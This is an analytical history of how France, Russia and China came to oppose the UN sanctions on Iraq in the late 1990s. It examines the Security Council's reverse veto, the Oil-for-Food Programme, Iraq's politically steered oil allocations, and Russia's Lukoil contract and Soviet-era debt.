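# How France, Russia and China turned against sanctions on Iraq in the late 1990s

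## The sanctions on Iraq and the rule that kept them in place

From August 1990 until May 2003, the United Nations Security Council kept Iraq under economic sanctions that covered almost all of its trade and finance. The Council's decisions on peace and security bind every UN member state. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold five of its fifteen seats permanently, and all five voted for the sanctions. By the middle of the 1990s, France, Russia and China wanted relief for Iraq, while Britain and the United States refused to end the embargo. It stayed in force largely because of how the Council had written its resolutions in 1990 and 1991.

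### What the Council banned and what it demanded

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 661 (1990)* by thirteen votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. Its stated purpose was to get Iraq out of Kuwait and restore the Kuwaiti government. It required states to stop all imports from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, stop their nationals from selling goods or weapons to either, and cut off money to the Iraqi government and Iraqi businesses. It exempted medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. The resolution set no expiry date for the sanctions and created a committee of all Council members, which became known as the 661 Committee, to monitor them.

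An American-led coalition achieved that purpose by force in February 1991, and the Council then gave the sanctions a new one. *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April, set the terms of a formal ceasefire, most of which concerned weapons. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of all its chemical and biological weapons, all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the factories and research sites behind them. It also had to renounce nuclear weapons, hand over any material usable in one, and accept monitoring afterwards so that it could not start again. Other parts dealt with the border, stolen Kuwaiti property, missing people, compensation for the invasion, terrorism and the foreign debts that Iraq had repudiated. The resolution passed by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. All five permanent members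 again voted in favour, including the Soviet Union, whose seat passed to Russia at the end of that year.

The Council divided the inspection work between two bodies. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, took the biological, chemical and missile programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, took the nuclear programme, with UNSCOM's help. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it owned, the Secretary-General had forty-five days to produce a plan for UNSCOM's work, and Iraq was to give up the weapons within forty-five days of the plan's approval. But UNSCOM was still inspecting in 1998. Its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, had expected Iraq to disarm fast so that it could sell oil again. Instead the Iraqis "decided to take the slow road", he later told the Independent Inquiry Committee, whose report *The Management of the United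 Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) is the fullest official history of the UN's relief scheme for Iraq.

UNSCOM and the Agency could find facts and report them. They had no power to lift anything.

### Two paragraphs with different tests

Resolution 687 separated what Iraq could buy from what it could sell, and much of the later quarrel came out of that separation.

Paragraph 21 concerned Iraq's purchases. The Council had just loosened the rules for food and essential civilian goods, and it promised to review the remaining ban on sales to Iraq every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", including its implementation of "all relevant resolutions". After each review the Council could "reduce or lift" the ban. The test was so loose that a government on the Council could find almost any Iraqi conduct relevant, and no particular act by Iraq would settle the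 matter.

Paragraph 22 concerned Iraq's exports, which in practice meant oil. Once the Council had approved a compensation scheme, and "upon Council agreement" that Iraq had done everything required by the disarmament provisions in paragraphs 8 to 13, the ban on buying Iraqi goods would have "no further force or effect". Paragraph 22 does not address missing Kuwaitis, human rights or who governs in Baghdad. Read alone, it appears to offer Iraq renewed oil sales in exchange for disarmament.

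But the trigger is "Council agreement", and disarmament without that agreement would have changed nothing. (A separate paragraph kept the arms embargo going until the Council decided otherwise, whatever happened to the oil.)

The promised review did not put the ban at risk of lapsing, because the ban continued if the members met after sixty days and disagreed. Six days after promising that review, the Council spelled out the same arrangement for the UN observer unit on the Iraq-Kuwait border in *Resolution 689 (1991)*. It noted that the unit "can be terminated only by a further decision of the Council", and that the Council would therefore review it every six months.

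### The reverse veto

Under the UN Charter, a Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes out of fifteen, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice a permanent member that abstains does not block a decision; one that votes no does. Applied to sanctions without an end date, the rule works like this:

1. To impose the sanctions, the Council needs nine votes and no veto. Resolution 661 had thirteen votes and resolution 687 had twelve.
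2. The sanctions then stay in force until the Council decides otherwise.
3. That later decision again needs nine votes and no veto.
4. A single permanent member can therefore keep the sanctions alive by voting against their end, even if everyone else has changed their mind.

In early 1995, the Middle East writer Sarah Graham-Brown called this power a "reverse veto" in the magazine MERIP. She took her definition from a 1994 study by Ian Johnstone, who observed that all five permanent members had to find that the resolution's objectives had been met, "as defined by each of them". Washington could therefore keep the sanctions in place by applying its own standard for Iraqi compliance, without persuading anyone else that the standard was right.

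France, Russia and China could not end the oil embargo without American agreement. Even if all ten elected members had voted with them, giving them thirteen votes when only nine were required, the United States or Britain could have vetoed the proposal. If Britain had also voted in favor, the vote would have been fourteen to one, and the American veto would still have blocked it.

Now suppose that the Council had written the embargo to expire every six months unless renewed. The burden moves to the other side:

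| Proposal before the Council | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End an open-ended embargo | France, Russia, China and ten elected members (13) | United States, United Kingdom (2) | Proposal fails, embargo continues |
| Renew an embargo that is about to expire | United States, United Kingdom and ten elected members (12) | France, Russia, China (3) | Proposal fails, embargo ends |

In the second case, France could have ended the embargo alone by using its veto. The permanent members had the same veto in both cases, but the effect of a failed vote was different. In 1990 and 1991, France, the Soviet Union and China had voted for a text under which the sanctions continued if a vote to lift them failed.

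At its second meeting, in August 1990, the 661 Committee decided to act only by consensus, so even an elected member could block an exception. The Independent Inquiry Committee went through the minutes but could not establish why the 661 Committee adopted this rule, which the Council itself did not have.

### The split of 1994 and 1995

For the first few years these rules caused little friction among the five, because Iraq was plainly obstructing the inspectors. In July 1993 Ekeus travelled to Baghdad to settle one such dispute, and according to the Independent Inquiry Committee he gave Iraq's leaders the impression that the Council might soon lift the sanctions under paragraph 22. Iraq broke off talks in New York about a limited sale of oil. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, told the French, Russian, British and American ambassadors that Baghdad's hopes were misplaced. He was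 right, because good relations with the inspectors did not guarantee agreement in the Council.

Later that year Iraq decided to hold out for a full lifting of the sanctions. France and Russia encouraged it, Graham-Brown wrote, and China generally supported them. The disagreement became public at the sanctions review of March 1994. The Moscow Times reported in *Despite Sanctions, Iraq Lures Foreign Business* that France, China and Russia asked only for a public statement recognising what Iraq had done so far, and that the United States blocked it.

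In October 1994 Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, sent some 70,000 troops towards the Kuwaiti border. All the Security Council's members voted for resolution 949 in response, but the crisis widened the gap among the five permanent members. In the Washington Institute's *Russian and French Policy Toward Iraq* (1994), Stephen Grummon, an American official on leave from the State Department, wrote that France and Russia treated the troop movement as a single event that called for its own response. They were not asking to waive the defined requirements for lifting sanctions, but they thought the process should have an end and that the troop movement should not affect it. Grummon expected a dispute at the next review, in November, over how long to test the new weapons-monitoring system. France and Russia wanted a fixed period, preferably six months, and the United States would presumably want no limit.

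France, Russia and China held that Iraq was coming close to satisfying paragraph 22, whose conditions were almost all about disarmament. Britain and the United States replied that sanctions should stay until Iraq complied with "all relevant resolutions", the phrase in paragraph 21. According to Graham-Brown, this ignored the separate terms of paragraph 22, and it is hard to see why the Council would have written two paragraphs if it meant the same test to apply to both. (What Washington really required of Iraq became a separate dispute.) The British and American case was stronger on the facts than on the text. Both camps quoted Ekeus, who had stated since September 1994 that the monitoring system was in place and under test, but who doubted Iraq's account of its past weapons work, especially the biological and chemical programmes.

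The three also had business in mind. Two French oil companies, Elf Aquitaine and Total, sent people to Baghdad as early as mid-1991 to discuss two giant fields in southern Iraq, according to *Big Powers Arm-Wrestle Over Iraqi Sanctions*, an October 1994 report in The Christian Science Monitor. In August 1994 a Chinese deputy foreign minister promised Iraq's foreign minister that China would do its utmost to end the "unfair blockade", and in September Russia and Iraq signed a cooperation agreement worth $10 billion. "It's just as crass as it appears to be," an American oil consultant told the newspaper. He and a Pentagon official also quoted in the report were not neutral observers of French and Russian motives, but the visits and the agreement are matters of fact. The Council split before the large oil contracts of the later 1990s were signed, so those contracts cannot have caused the split,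 but the hope of winning them could have, since the oil companies were already visiting Baghdad before it happened.

Iraq recognised Kuwait's sovereignty and borders in November 1994, after Russian diplomacy, and France resumed low-level diplomatic relations with Baghdad in January 1995. General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in the summer of 1995. Many disclosures about those programmes followed, and the Council indefinitely postponed considering whether to lift or modify the sanctions. The disclosures badly damaged the case made by France, Russia and China, because even if they had read paragraph 22 correctly, Iraq had been much further from meeting it than they had claimed.

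### Oil-for-Food

The United States had already made a concession a few months before the defection. Support in the Council for lifting or changing the sanctions was growing, and according to the Independent Inquiry Committee, Washington led the effort to pass resolution 986 in April 1995, with terms that Iraq might find easier to accept. The Council had made a similar offer in 1991, when resolutions 706 and 712 would have let Iraq sell up to $1.6 billion of oil over six months under UN control. Iraq had refused, partly because it feared that relief would remove the pressure to end the sanctions altogether. It refused resolution 986 too at first, and negotiated seriously only after Hussein Kamel's defection had removed the prospect of a quick end to the sanctions. It signed an agreement with the UN in May 1996.

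Under the resulting Oil-for-Food Programme, Iraq could at first export $2 billion of oil every 180 days. Buyers had to pay into a UN account rather than to Baghdad. The UN set aside 53 percent of the money for food, medicine and other civilian goods in central and southern Iraq and 13 percent for the Kurdish north, where UN agencies handled the supplies because of the regime's hostility to the Kurds. Up to 30 percent went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Most of the rest covered the UN's administrative costs and the weapons inspections.

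Iraq chose its own customers and suppliers, and soon used that freedom for political ends. UN experts known as oil overseers checked the oil contracts against a pricing formula that the 661 Committee had approved, and the Committee itself reviewed contracts for goods. Any one member could hold up a goods contract by objecting within two days for food and medicine, or seven days for most other goods. If no member objected in that time, the contract passed.

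The Council called the Programme "a temporary measure", and unlike the embargo, it would expire unless the Council renewed it about every six months. France, Russia or China could have vetoed a renewal, but that would have stopped the food and medicine while leaving the embargo in place. They could still bargain over the Programme's size and rules, and it grew a great deal. By 2003 Iraq had sold more than $64 billion of oil through it.

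The main dates in the history of the sanctions are these:

- August 1990: Iraq invades Kuwait, and the Council imposes sanctions in resolution 661.
- April 1991: The Council ties the end of the oil embargo to disarmament in resolution 687.
- October 1994: Iraqi troops move towards Kuwait, and the five permanent members divide over what this means for the sanctions.
- April 1995: The Council adopts resolution 986, the basis of Oil-for-Food.
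- Summer 1995: Hussein Kamel defects.
- May 1996: Iraq and the UN agree on the terms of the Programme. The first oil leaves in December.
- February 1998: The Council raises the limit on oil sales to $5.256 billion per half-year period.
- December 1998: UNSCOM's inspectors leave Iraq, shortly before American and British air strikes.
- December 1999: The Council removes the limit on oil sales and replaces UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, in resolution 1284.
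- May 2002: Resolution 1409 confines the 661 Committee's review to goods with a possible military use.
- March to May 2003: An American-led coalition invades Iraq and overthrows Saddam Hussein. The Council ends the economic sanctions on 22 May.

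## How Iraq rewarded governments that opposed the sanctions

Iraq had no vote in the Security Council, but from December 1996 the UN let it choose who bought its oil. Saddam Hussein's primary goal between 1991 and 2003 was to have the sanctions lifted, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report. The group was the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the invasion.

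Foreign companies could do two kinds of business with Saddam Hussein's government. The first was a deferred contract to develop an oil field, which a company could agree while sanctions were in force, though the main work and profit could begin only after sanctions ended. Russia's Lukoil held such a contract for the West Qurna field, and the French companies Elf and Total negotiated for Majnoon and Nahr Umar. The second was trade under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which was legal and paid companies immediately. Both gave a company's home government a reason to side with Iraq, but they rewarded different behaviour.

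### The value of a deferred contract

A deferred contract earns nothing until the sanctions end, so its value today depends on how soon the holder expects that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the sanctions have the same chance of ending at any moment, at a rate of h per year. An h of 0.1 means an average wait of ten years, and an h of 0.5 an average wait of two. The company discounts future money at a rate of r per year, because it would rather have a dollar now than a dollar later. If the contract will be worth V on the day the sanctions end, its value today is:

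V × h / (h + r)

The formula averages over every possible date. The chance that the sanctions end in a short interval dt around time t is h × e^(−ht) × dt, and V received at that time is worth V × e^(−rt) today. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for all future dates gives the formula. With V at $1 billion and r at 10 percent, it produces these values:

| Rate of lifting (h) | Average wait | Value today |
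|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | $167 million |
| 0.1 | 10 years | $500 million |
| 0.5 | 2 years | $833 million |

The contract is worth $333 million more in the third row than in the second, even though no wells have been drilled. Its holder gains from anything that brings the end of the sanctions closer, including its own government's diplomacy. The reverse veto limited how much that diplomacy could achieve. If French and Russian pressure raised h only from 0.1 to 0.12, the contract's value would rise by about $45 million.

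The contract could also be lost before the sanctions ended, if Iraq cancelled it or a new government in Baghdad refused to honour it. If this happens at a rate of c per year, the contract's value falls to V × h / (h + r + c), where V is its value once the sanctions end, h is the yearly rate at which they might be lifted, and r is the discount rate. With h, r and c all at 0.1, a billion-dollar contract is worth $333 million, compared with $500 million without this risk. So the holder had reason to want the sanctions lifted while Saddam's government was still in power, and to stay on good terms with it in the meantime.

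### Trade that paid at once

Companies that sold medicine to Iraq or bought its crude oil under the Programme made their money while sanctions were in force. They needed Iraq to keep choosing them, and they did better when it turned their rivals away. Those rivals could return if the embargo ended, so these companies might well have preferred expanding the Programme to ending the embargo.

Serge Boidevaix, a former French diplomat who received Iraqi oil, wrote to Baghdad in October 1999 that he was happy the Security Council had raised the ceiling on Iraq's oil exports to $8.3 billion. He added that the French side had proposed an increase without limits, and he asked for more than the 5 million barrels he already had. His letter appears in *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the final report of the UN's Independent Inquiry Committee, which Paul Volcker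 led.

Iraq chose its trading partners partly by their governments' stance on the sanctions. A government could therefore win trade for its companies by arguing against the sanctions even if they stayed in place, whereas deferred contracts would pay only if the sanctions were lifted.

Over the life of the Programme, Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies.

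### How Iraq chose its buyers

At first, Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization (SOMO) sold to almost anyone. The oil industry had decayed under sanctions, the UN scheme was untested, and the oil minister, Amer Rashid, worried about finding customers. The first buyer was an American, Oscar Wyatt, followed by BP, Shell, Chevron, Total and Lukoil. Russian companies bought the most even in this first six-month phase, so Russia's place at the top of the list of buyers does not by itself prove political favour.

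By the middle of 1997 Iraq's leaders were steering the sales. A SOMO table dated 19 June 1997 sorted the buyers into "friendly countries", "special requests" and "others". Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, later told the Independent Inquiry Committee that Iraq preferred companies from countries it saw as friendly, above all those on the Security Council. From the fourth phase, in mid-1998, the procedure ran as follows:

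1. SOMO revised the previous phase's list of buyers on instructions from the leadership.
2. Rashid sent the list to a "Command Council" under the vice president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, which changed it on political grounds. Ramadan handled Russia, China and the Arab and Islamic countries. Aziz handled France and Italy.
3. Saddam approved the final version.
4. Each recipient named a company to sign a contract with SOMO, and the contract then went to the UN for approval.

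Every entry on the list was an oil allocation, or voucher, which gave its holder the right to buy a set quantity of Iraqi oil. SOMO gave "regular" allocations to established oil companies and "special" ones to politicians, parties, activists and others whom Iraq considered its friends. Recipients of special allocations did not need a tanker or any knowledge of the oil business, because they could sell the right to a trader for a few cents a barrel.

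Iraq had first tried the same method on the United States, when Ramadan and Rashid persuaded Saddam to allocate oil to American companies in the hope of softening American policy. Ramadan said that when he saw no change, the oil went to Russian companies instead. In mid-1998 the leadership decided to refuse direct allocations to American, British and Japanese companies because their governments opposed lifting the sanctions. It decided to favor French, Russian and Chinese companies instead.

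Much of this account rests on what captured ministers told investigators, and the Iraq Survey Group warned that such men feared prosecution and tended to blame people who were dead or out of reach. But Ramadan and Aziz were describing their own part in the system, and SOMO's tables support their account. In each of the six phases from late 1997 to late 2000, people and companies from Russia, France and China received the three largest shares of the oil allocations.

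### The path of one allocation

In May 1999 SOMO set aside 3 million barrels for Charles Pasqua, a former French interior minister. His diplomatic adviser, Bernard Guillet, visited Baghdad in June. According to a letter SOMO drafted at the time, Guillet named a Swiss company, Genmar, to take the oil. The Iraqis wanted a French company, but he told them this was impossible for political reasons. He also declined to supply a written authorisation from Pasqua, for fear of scandal. Genmar signed the contract on 19 June.

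That autumn, Genmar sold the crude on to Total for two cents a barrel above the official price. Elias Firzli, a friend of Guillet's and a consultant to Total, had brought Genmar into the deal. Total asked its bank, BNP, to issue the letter of credit (the bank's promise to pay) in Genmar's name and to leave Total's name out. BNP also held the UN's account for the Programme. The UN contract therefore showed a Swiss buyer but not the French politician or the French oil company. Total had its own refineries, but the Independent Inquiry Committee does not identify the one that processed the crude.

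Between October 1999 and October 2000, Guillet made seven cash withdrawals totaling $234,000 from Firzli's bank account in Geneva. Firzli described the money as a commission of two to three cents a barrel. That fits the 11 million barrels Iraq allocated in Pasqua's name over three phases, which would have earned $220,000 to $330,000 at that rate. Guillet agreed that he had collected the cash but said that it was not for his own benefit and that he had passed some of it to Firzli and to two Iraqis in Geneva. He denied any part in the oil sales. He also said that when he told Pasqua of the Iraqi offer, Pasqua joked about becoming "the king of petrol", then said he hoped Guillet had refused. Pasqua denied being told of an offer or receiving any money, and the bank records trace the cash only as far as Guillet.

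### The discount that gave allocations their value

The right to buy Iraqi oil was worth paying a middleman for only if the official price was below the market price. *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?* (Hsieh and Moretti 2006) tests whether Iraq deliberately kept its official price low so that buyers could afford bribes.

Iraqi oil differs in quality from other crudes, so some difference in price is normal. The two economists therefore compared the price gap between Iraqi oil and its close substitutes before and during the Programme, and treated the change as a sign of underpricing. Hypothetically, if Iraqi crude sold for 50 cents a barrel less than a similar crude before the Programme and 90 cents less during it, the underpricing would be 40 cents. Their central estimate was that Iraq collected $1.3 billion in bribes this way, or 2 percent of its oil revenue.

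The Independent Inquiry Committee used Iraqi ledgers and bank records to identify $228.8 million in illegal surcharges on oil. Part of the difference may be money that was not recorded in the ledgers. But a price gap does not show how the buyer, the middleman and Baghdad divided the proceeds, and some of the discount may have been legitimate compensation for the risk of buying from a run-down oil industry.

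### What the three countries bought

Russian companies contracted for about $19.3 billion of oil, or 30 percent of all sales. French companies were second with $4.4 billion, unless purchases by a Chinese state company's London subsidiary count as Chinese, which would put China second with $4.9 billion. Including those purchases, companies from the three countries contracted for about 45 percent of the oil.

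These figures are what companies paid for the oil, and their profits were far smaller. Lukoil told investigators that one of its subsidiaries had earned three cents a barrel, or $112,255, by reselling oil from a contract in 2001. At $18 a barrel, $19.3 billion buys about 1.1 billion barrels. A margin of three cents a barrel would have earned about $32 million, and a margin of ten cents about $107 million. This calculation is rough, because oil prices varied widely and refiners had other ways to profit from the crude. Even so, the oil trade was worth much less to Russia than $19.3 billion, and sales of goods to Iraq may have mattered more to Russian industry.

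In Russia, the state itself shared out the oil. At the start of each phase, the Ministry of Fuel and Energy usually sent Baghdad a list of companies and quantities. The minister signed one such list, from May 1999. When the oil company Tatneft asked Iraq for more oil in March 1999, Iraq's deputy oil minister refused because the Russian ministry had not given Tatneft a share. Russian officials did not dispute that the May 1999 list was genuine, but told the Independent Inquiry Committee that the ministry had nominated companies but had not distributed allocations, and that the list was an internal matter unrelated to the sanctions.

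Two large firms, Total and SOCAP, made about 74 percent of French purchases. With so few French buyers and so much oil on offer, other firms began to pose as French. The Swiss trader Vitol bought oil as "Vitol France", a company that did not exist. In October 1998 a French sanctions official complained to an Iraqi diplomat in Paris that British and American firms were exploiting Iraq's preference for French ones, and the following month Ramadan ordered ministries to demand proof of where companies were registered. The complaint is unusually direct evidence that someone in the French government knew of the preference and wanted to protect it. But Total and SOCAP stopped buying directly from Iraq after it began demanding surcharges in the autumn of 2000, and France dropped out of the leading group of buyers.

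American companies could still buy Iraqi oil under this policy. Minority staff on a U.S. Senate subcommittee identified 102 cargoes, totalling more than 200 million barrels, that the American trader Bayoil bought while the surcharges were in force, mostly from third parties. Bayoil's own contracts under the Programme came to only 5.7 million barrels, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Oil Allocations and Sales Summary by Contracting Company*. Iraq controlled the first sale, and therefore who collected a commission before the oil reached its final buyer.

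### Allocations to politicians and diplomats

Iraqi records name many individuals and parties as recipients of special allocations. Some of the most prominent were Russian or French:

| Name in Iraqi records | Position | Barrels allocated | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party of the Russian Federation | Party of Gennady Zyuganov, runner-up in the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections | 125.1 million | Zyuganov did not reply to the inquiry |
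| Vladimir Zhirinovsky | Leader of the Liberal Democratic Party of Russia | 73 million | Denied receiving "a single cent" from Iraq |
| Charles Pasqua | Former French interior minister | 11 million | Denied knowing of any offer |
| Jean-Bernard Mérimée | French ambassador to the UN, 1991 to 1995 | About 6 million | Admitted one allocation, denied knowing of others |
| Alexander Voloshin | Chief of staff to the Russian president | 4.3 million | Denied requesting or receiving any |

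The Independent Inquiry Committee was not a court, and the strength of its evidence varies a great deal from one name to the next.

Mérimée's case is the clearest because he admitted selling 2 million barrels of oil in 2001 and having his commission of about $165,725 sent to a bank in Morocco. He was a special adviser to the UN Secretary-General at the time. He said that Aziz had offered him the oil as a personal gesture because he had been a "fair negotiator" when the Council was setting up the Programme. As ambassador, he had argued for lifting the sanctions once Iraq met its obligations on weapons. But his name first appears in SOMO's lists six years after he left that post, and there is no evidence that he expected oil while he held it.

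In 1997 Zhirinovsky wrote to the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow, naming the person who would negotiate over his party's "oil quota". Bayoil financed at least 28 shipments of oil allocated in his name. Between May and September 1999 it sent $1,681,885 in five payments to a Liberian company linked to a Bayoil employee. Within days of each payment, that company sent on nearly the same amount, marked in favour of Igor Lebedev, Zhirinovsky's son. According to the news report *Russia rejects oil-for-food report*, Zhirinovsky called the idea that he had traded political support for oil "absurd" and said he had always opposed the sanctions. His long opposition is relevant to whether the oil changed his mind, but it does not explain the payments in the bank records.

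The evidence against Voloshin is much weaker. A US Senate subcommittee's *Report on Oil Allocations Granted to the Russian Presidential Council* (2005) described how Bayoil shipped oil allocated to the council, which Voloshin led, and paid millions of dollars to intermediaries in Cyprus and the Channel Islands. Five months later the Independent Inquiry Committee examined a request to Iraq for oil, signed in Voloshin's name. The signature did not resemble his known ones, the Russian government said that the letter's reference number matched no document from the president's office, and the committee could not connect him with the company that bought the oil. An entry in SOMO's books is good evidence of whom Iraq believed it was rewarding, but somebody else could have used that person's name.

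### Evidence that the rewards changed policy

One Iraqi official who had worked on the allocations said that recipients did not have to do Iraq a particular favour, and that expressing support was often enough. Rashid said that Iraq sometimes gave people more oil as they campaigned harder against the sanctions. The French businessman Claude Kaspereit set up a company in 1998 to trade Iraqi crude. In November 2000 he flew a group of anti-sanctions activists to Baghdad without UN permission, and Iraq then began to grant him allocations, which eventually reached 9.5 million barrels. This sequence is consistent with his having made the flight to obtain oil, but he could also have made it out of conviction.

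There is less evidence about governments. *Oil for What?* (2005), a law article based on data about underpriced Iraqi oil contracts, found that countries with seats on the Security Council received more of them. This is what one would expect if Iraq was trying to buy votes, but it does not prove that any government agreed to the exchange, and according to the article, conclusive proof may never be possible.

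The timing is also evidence against the idea that Iraq simply bought the three governments' opposition to the sanctions. France, Russia and China had broken with Washington over the sanctions by March 1994, almost three years before Iraq sold any oil under the Programme, so the allocations cannot have caused the break. They may have discouraged the three from changing course later, because Iraq revised the list every six months and could move a country's share elsewhere, as it did with the American share. The United States was the only permanent member that Iraq is known to have offered oil in the hope of reversing its policy, and the attempt failed. France, Russia and China already agreed with much of Iraq's case against the sanctions when the oil sales began, and SOMO's lists cannot show whether Iraq was paying a government to change its position or to keep it.

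## Russia: the Lukoil contract and the Soviet-era debt

Russian companies bought more oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme than companies from any other country, but the programme did not cover Russia's two largest claims on Iraq. One was a contract that gave the oil company Lukoil and two Russian state firms the right to develop part of West Qurna, a giant field in southern Iraq. The other was a debt of several billion dollars, largely for Soviet weapons. Russia could receive no money from either while Iraq's oil revenue went into a UN account.

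### The West Qurna agreement

Russia paid little attention to Iraq in the first years after the Soviet collapse. That changed in 1993, according to Notte (2017) in *Russian-American Cooperation in the Middle East*, when Russia and Iraq agreed to honour Cold War contracts. In April 1995 they signed an agreement, with a stated value of $15 billion, that gave Russian companies drilling rights at the large West Qurna and North Rumaila oil fields. In March 1997, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Russia's energy minister, Pyotr Rodionov, went to Baghdad to discuss a $12 billion deal that would start once the sanctions ended.

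That year Lukoil, the state companies Zarubezhneft and Machinoimport, and an Iraqi company signed a production-sharing agreement for the second stage of West Qurna. Under such agreements, the foreign companies pay to develop the field. Once it produces oil, they take some to recover their costs and divide the rest with the state, so they gain if the oil price rises or the field yields more than expected.

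In a list of Iraqi oil deals from late 1997, the Washington Institute valued the agreement at about $4 billion, and later press reports gave $3.7 billion. The CIA's *Senior Executive Intelligence Brief* (2002) put the consortium's entitlement at 4 billion barrels or more over the life of the contract, which would be worth $72 billion or more at $18 a barrel. The $4 billion figure is probably closer to the cost of the project than to the value of the oil.

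The CIA's figure of 4 billion barrels also calls for some caution. The Washington Institute expected West Qurna to produce 600,000 barrels a day, or about 219 million a year. At that rate, the consortium would have needed the field's entire output for about eighteen years to receive 4 billion barrels. Either the CIA counted the oil before Iraq took its share, or it assumed a much higher output.

The agreement required Russia to spend $200 million while the sanctions were still in place, and to lend Iraq another $100 million to buy equipment.

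### Work that the sanctions forbade

Resolution 661 prohibited almost exactly what the Lukoil contract required, and the resolution's humanitarian exceptions did not cover drilling for oil. Lukoil therefore could not fulfil the contract without breaking sanctions that its own government had voted for.

Iraq could gain whether or not Lukoil started work at West Qurna. Open work there by a major Russian company would have damaged the embargo, and a delay gave Baghdad grounds to cancel the contract whenever it wished. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq hoped that such contracts would give Russia and other countries a significant economic interest in ending the sanctions.

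Money alone would probably not have kept Lukoil from starting work, as a rough calculation suggests. The previous section's formula for a deferred contract, V × h / (h + r + c), discounts its value once the sanctions end (V). Suppose that the rate of lifting (h), the discount rate (r) and the risk of losing the contract (c) are all 10 percent a year, and that spending the $200 million would remove the risk of loss:

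1. Without the spending, the contract is worth V/3 today.
2. With the spending, c falls to zero and the contract is worth V/2, a gain of V/6.
3. If the consortium recovers its $200 million on the day the sanctions end, that repayment is worth $100 million today, so the net cost of the spending is $100 million.
4. The spending pays for itself if V/6 exceeds $100 million, which means a V above $600 million.

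A profit of $600 million on 4 billion barrels is 15 cents a barrel, before allowing for the years it would take to pump the oil. These rates are hypothetical, and the real risk of cancellation would not have fallen to zero. But the threshold is low enough to make Lukoil's explanation believable that it was inactive because the sanctions prevented it from working.

By 1999 Russian nationalists and communists had long been urging the government to defy the sanctions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Security Council Remains Split Over Policy Toward Iraq* argued that NATO's air war against Yugoslavia that spring could strengthen their case. NATO had bombed without the Security Council's permission, so the opposition could ask why Russia should obey the Council over Iraq. Yet Lukoil's project stayed frozen, according to the company's own history of it, *WestQurna 2*.

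### Three figures for one debt

Iraq began to buy Soviet weapons in the late 1950s, and the Soviet Union also built more than 80 large factories there over the next three decades. Much of Iraq's borrowing came later. Iraq entered the 1980s with $35 billion in reserves and almost no foreign debt, but used up the reserves early in its war with Iran. It bought an estimated $54.7 billion of arms from all suppliers between 1980 and 1989. These figures come from *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)*, an annex to the Iraq Survey Group's report. The annex also describes the Soviet and Russian loans as finance for military programmes.

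Published figures for the amount that Iraq owed Moscow differ by a factor of more than two:

| Amount | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | End of 1990 | The Washington Institute's table of Iraq's foreign debts, compiled from press reports |
| $8.5 billion | End of the Cold War | Amount later given by Alexei Kudrin, Russia's finance minister, without interest |
| $12 billion or $12.9 billion | February 2008 | Total debt when Russia agreed to write most of it off |

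Rigzone's *Lukoil Poised to Reinvest in $3.7 Billion Iraq Oil Field* gives Iraq's debt to Russia in 2008 as $12.9 billion, and Oneindia's *Russia writes off Iraqi debt* gives it as $12 billion. The lower figure looks like a rounded version of the higher one. Kudrin announced that Russia would cancel 93 percent of the debt and that Iraq would repay the remaining $900 million. Seven percent of $12.9 billion is $903 million, while seven percent of $12 billion is only $840 million.

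Interest could account for the whole difference between $8.5 billion and $12.9 billion. A compound rate of about 2.5 percent a year over the seventeen years from the end of 1990 would produce it, and that is a modest rate for a borrower that was not paying.

Interest cannot explain the gap between $5 billion and $8.5 billion, because Kudrin's figure excluded it. If he described it correctly, Iraq already owed $8.5 billion in principal when the Soviet Union collapsed, and the $5 billion figure was too low. The press reports behind the lower figure may have left out some loans, or converted Soviet roubles into dollars at a different rate. The resemblance to a single loan growing with interest is misleading, even though $5 billion at the end of 1990, growing at 5.7 percent a year, would reach $8.5 billion in the middle of 2000 and $12.9 billion at the start of 2008.

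### Whom Iraq would have paid first

The Programme set nothing aside for Iraq's old creditors, so Russia could not expect repayment until Iraq controlled its own oil revenue again. This gave the Russian state a financial reason to want the embargo lifted, as Lukoil already had through its contract.

But many other claimants would have been waiting for the same money. *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)* puts Western credits at $35 billion in principal, and money from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates at $30 to $40 billion. The Gulf states considered their money a loan, while Iraq regarded it as their contribution to a war fought partly on their behalf. Compensation for Kuwait also took 25 percent of Iraq's oil sales, even after the UN reduced that share in December 2000.

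If an Iraq free of sanctions had earned $10 billion a year from oil, about the average under the Programme, and paid a tenth of it to its creditors in proportion to their claims, Russia would have received about $108 million a year. This counts the Gulf money at $35 billion and Russia's principal at $8.5 billion, which gives Russia about 11 percent of the claims. Interest at 2.5 percent would have added $212 million a year, so the debt would have kept growing. Without the Gulf states, Russia would have received $195 million a year, still less than the interest. With the Gulf states included and oil revenue doubled, it would have received $217 million a year, barely enough to stop the debt from growing.

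Russia would thus have recovered very little if Iraq had treated all its creditors equally. Moscow's hopes made more sense if Iraq would pay Russia first, and there was some reason to expect that it would. Saddam's government had resisted Western attempts to reschedule its debts through the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank because it believed it could get better terms from one country at a time. Negotiating separately also meant that it could favour a friendly creditor. A successor that depended on American support would be more likely to ask all its creditors for the same large reduction, as Iraq eventually did. The debt therefore gave Moscow a reason to want sanctions to end while Saddam was still in power, though no Russian official is on record as having made this calculation.

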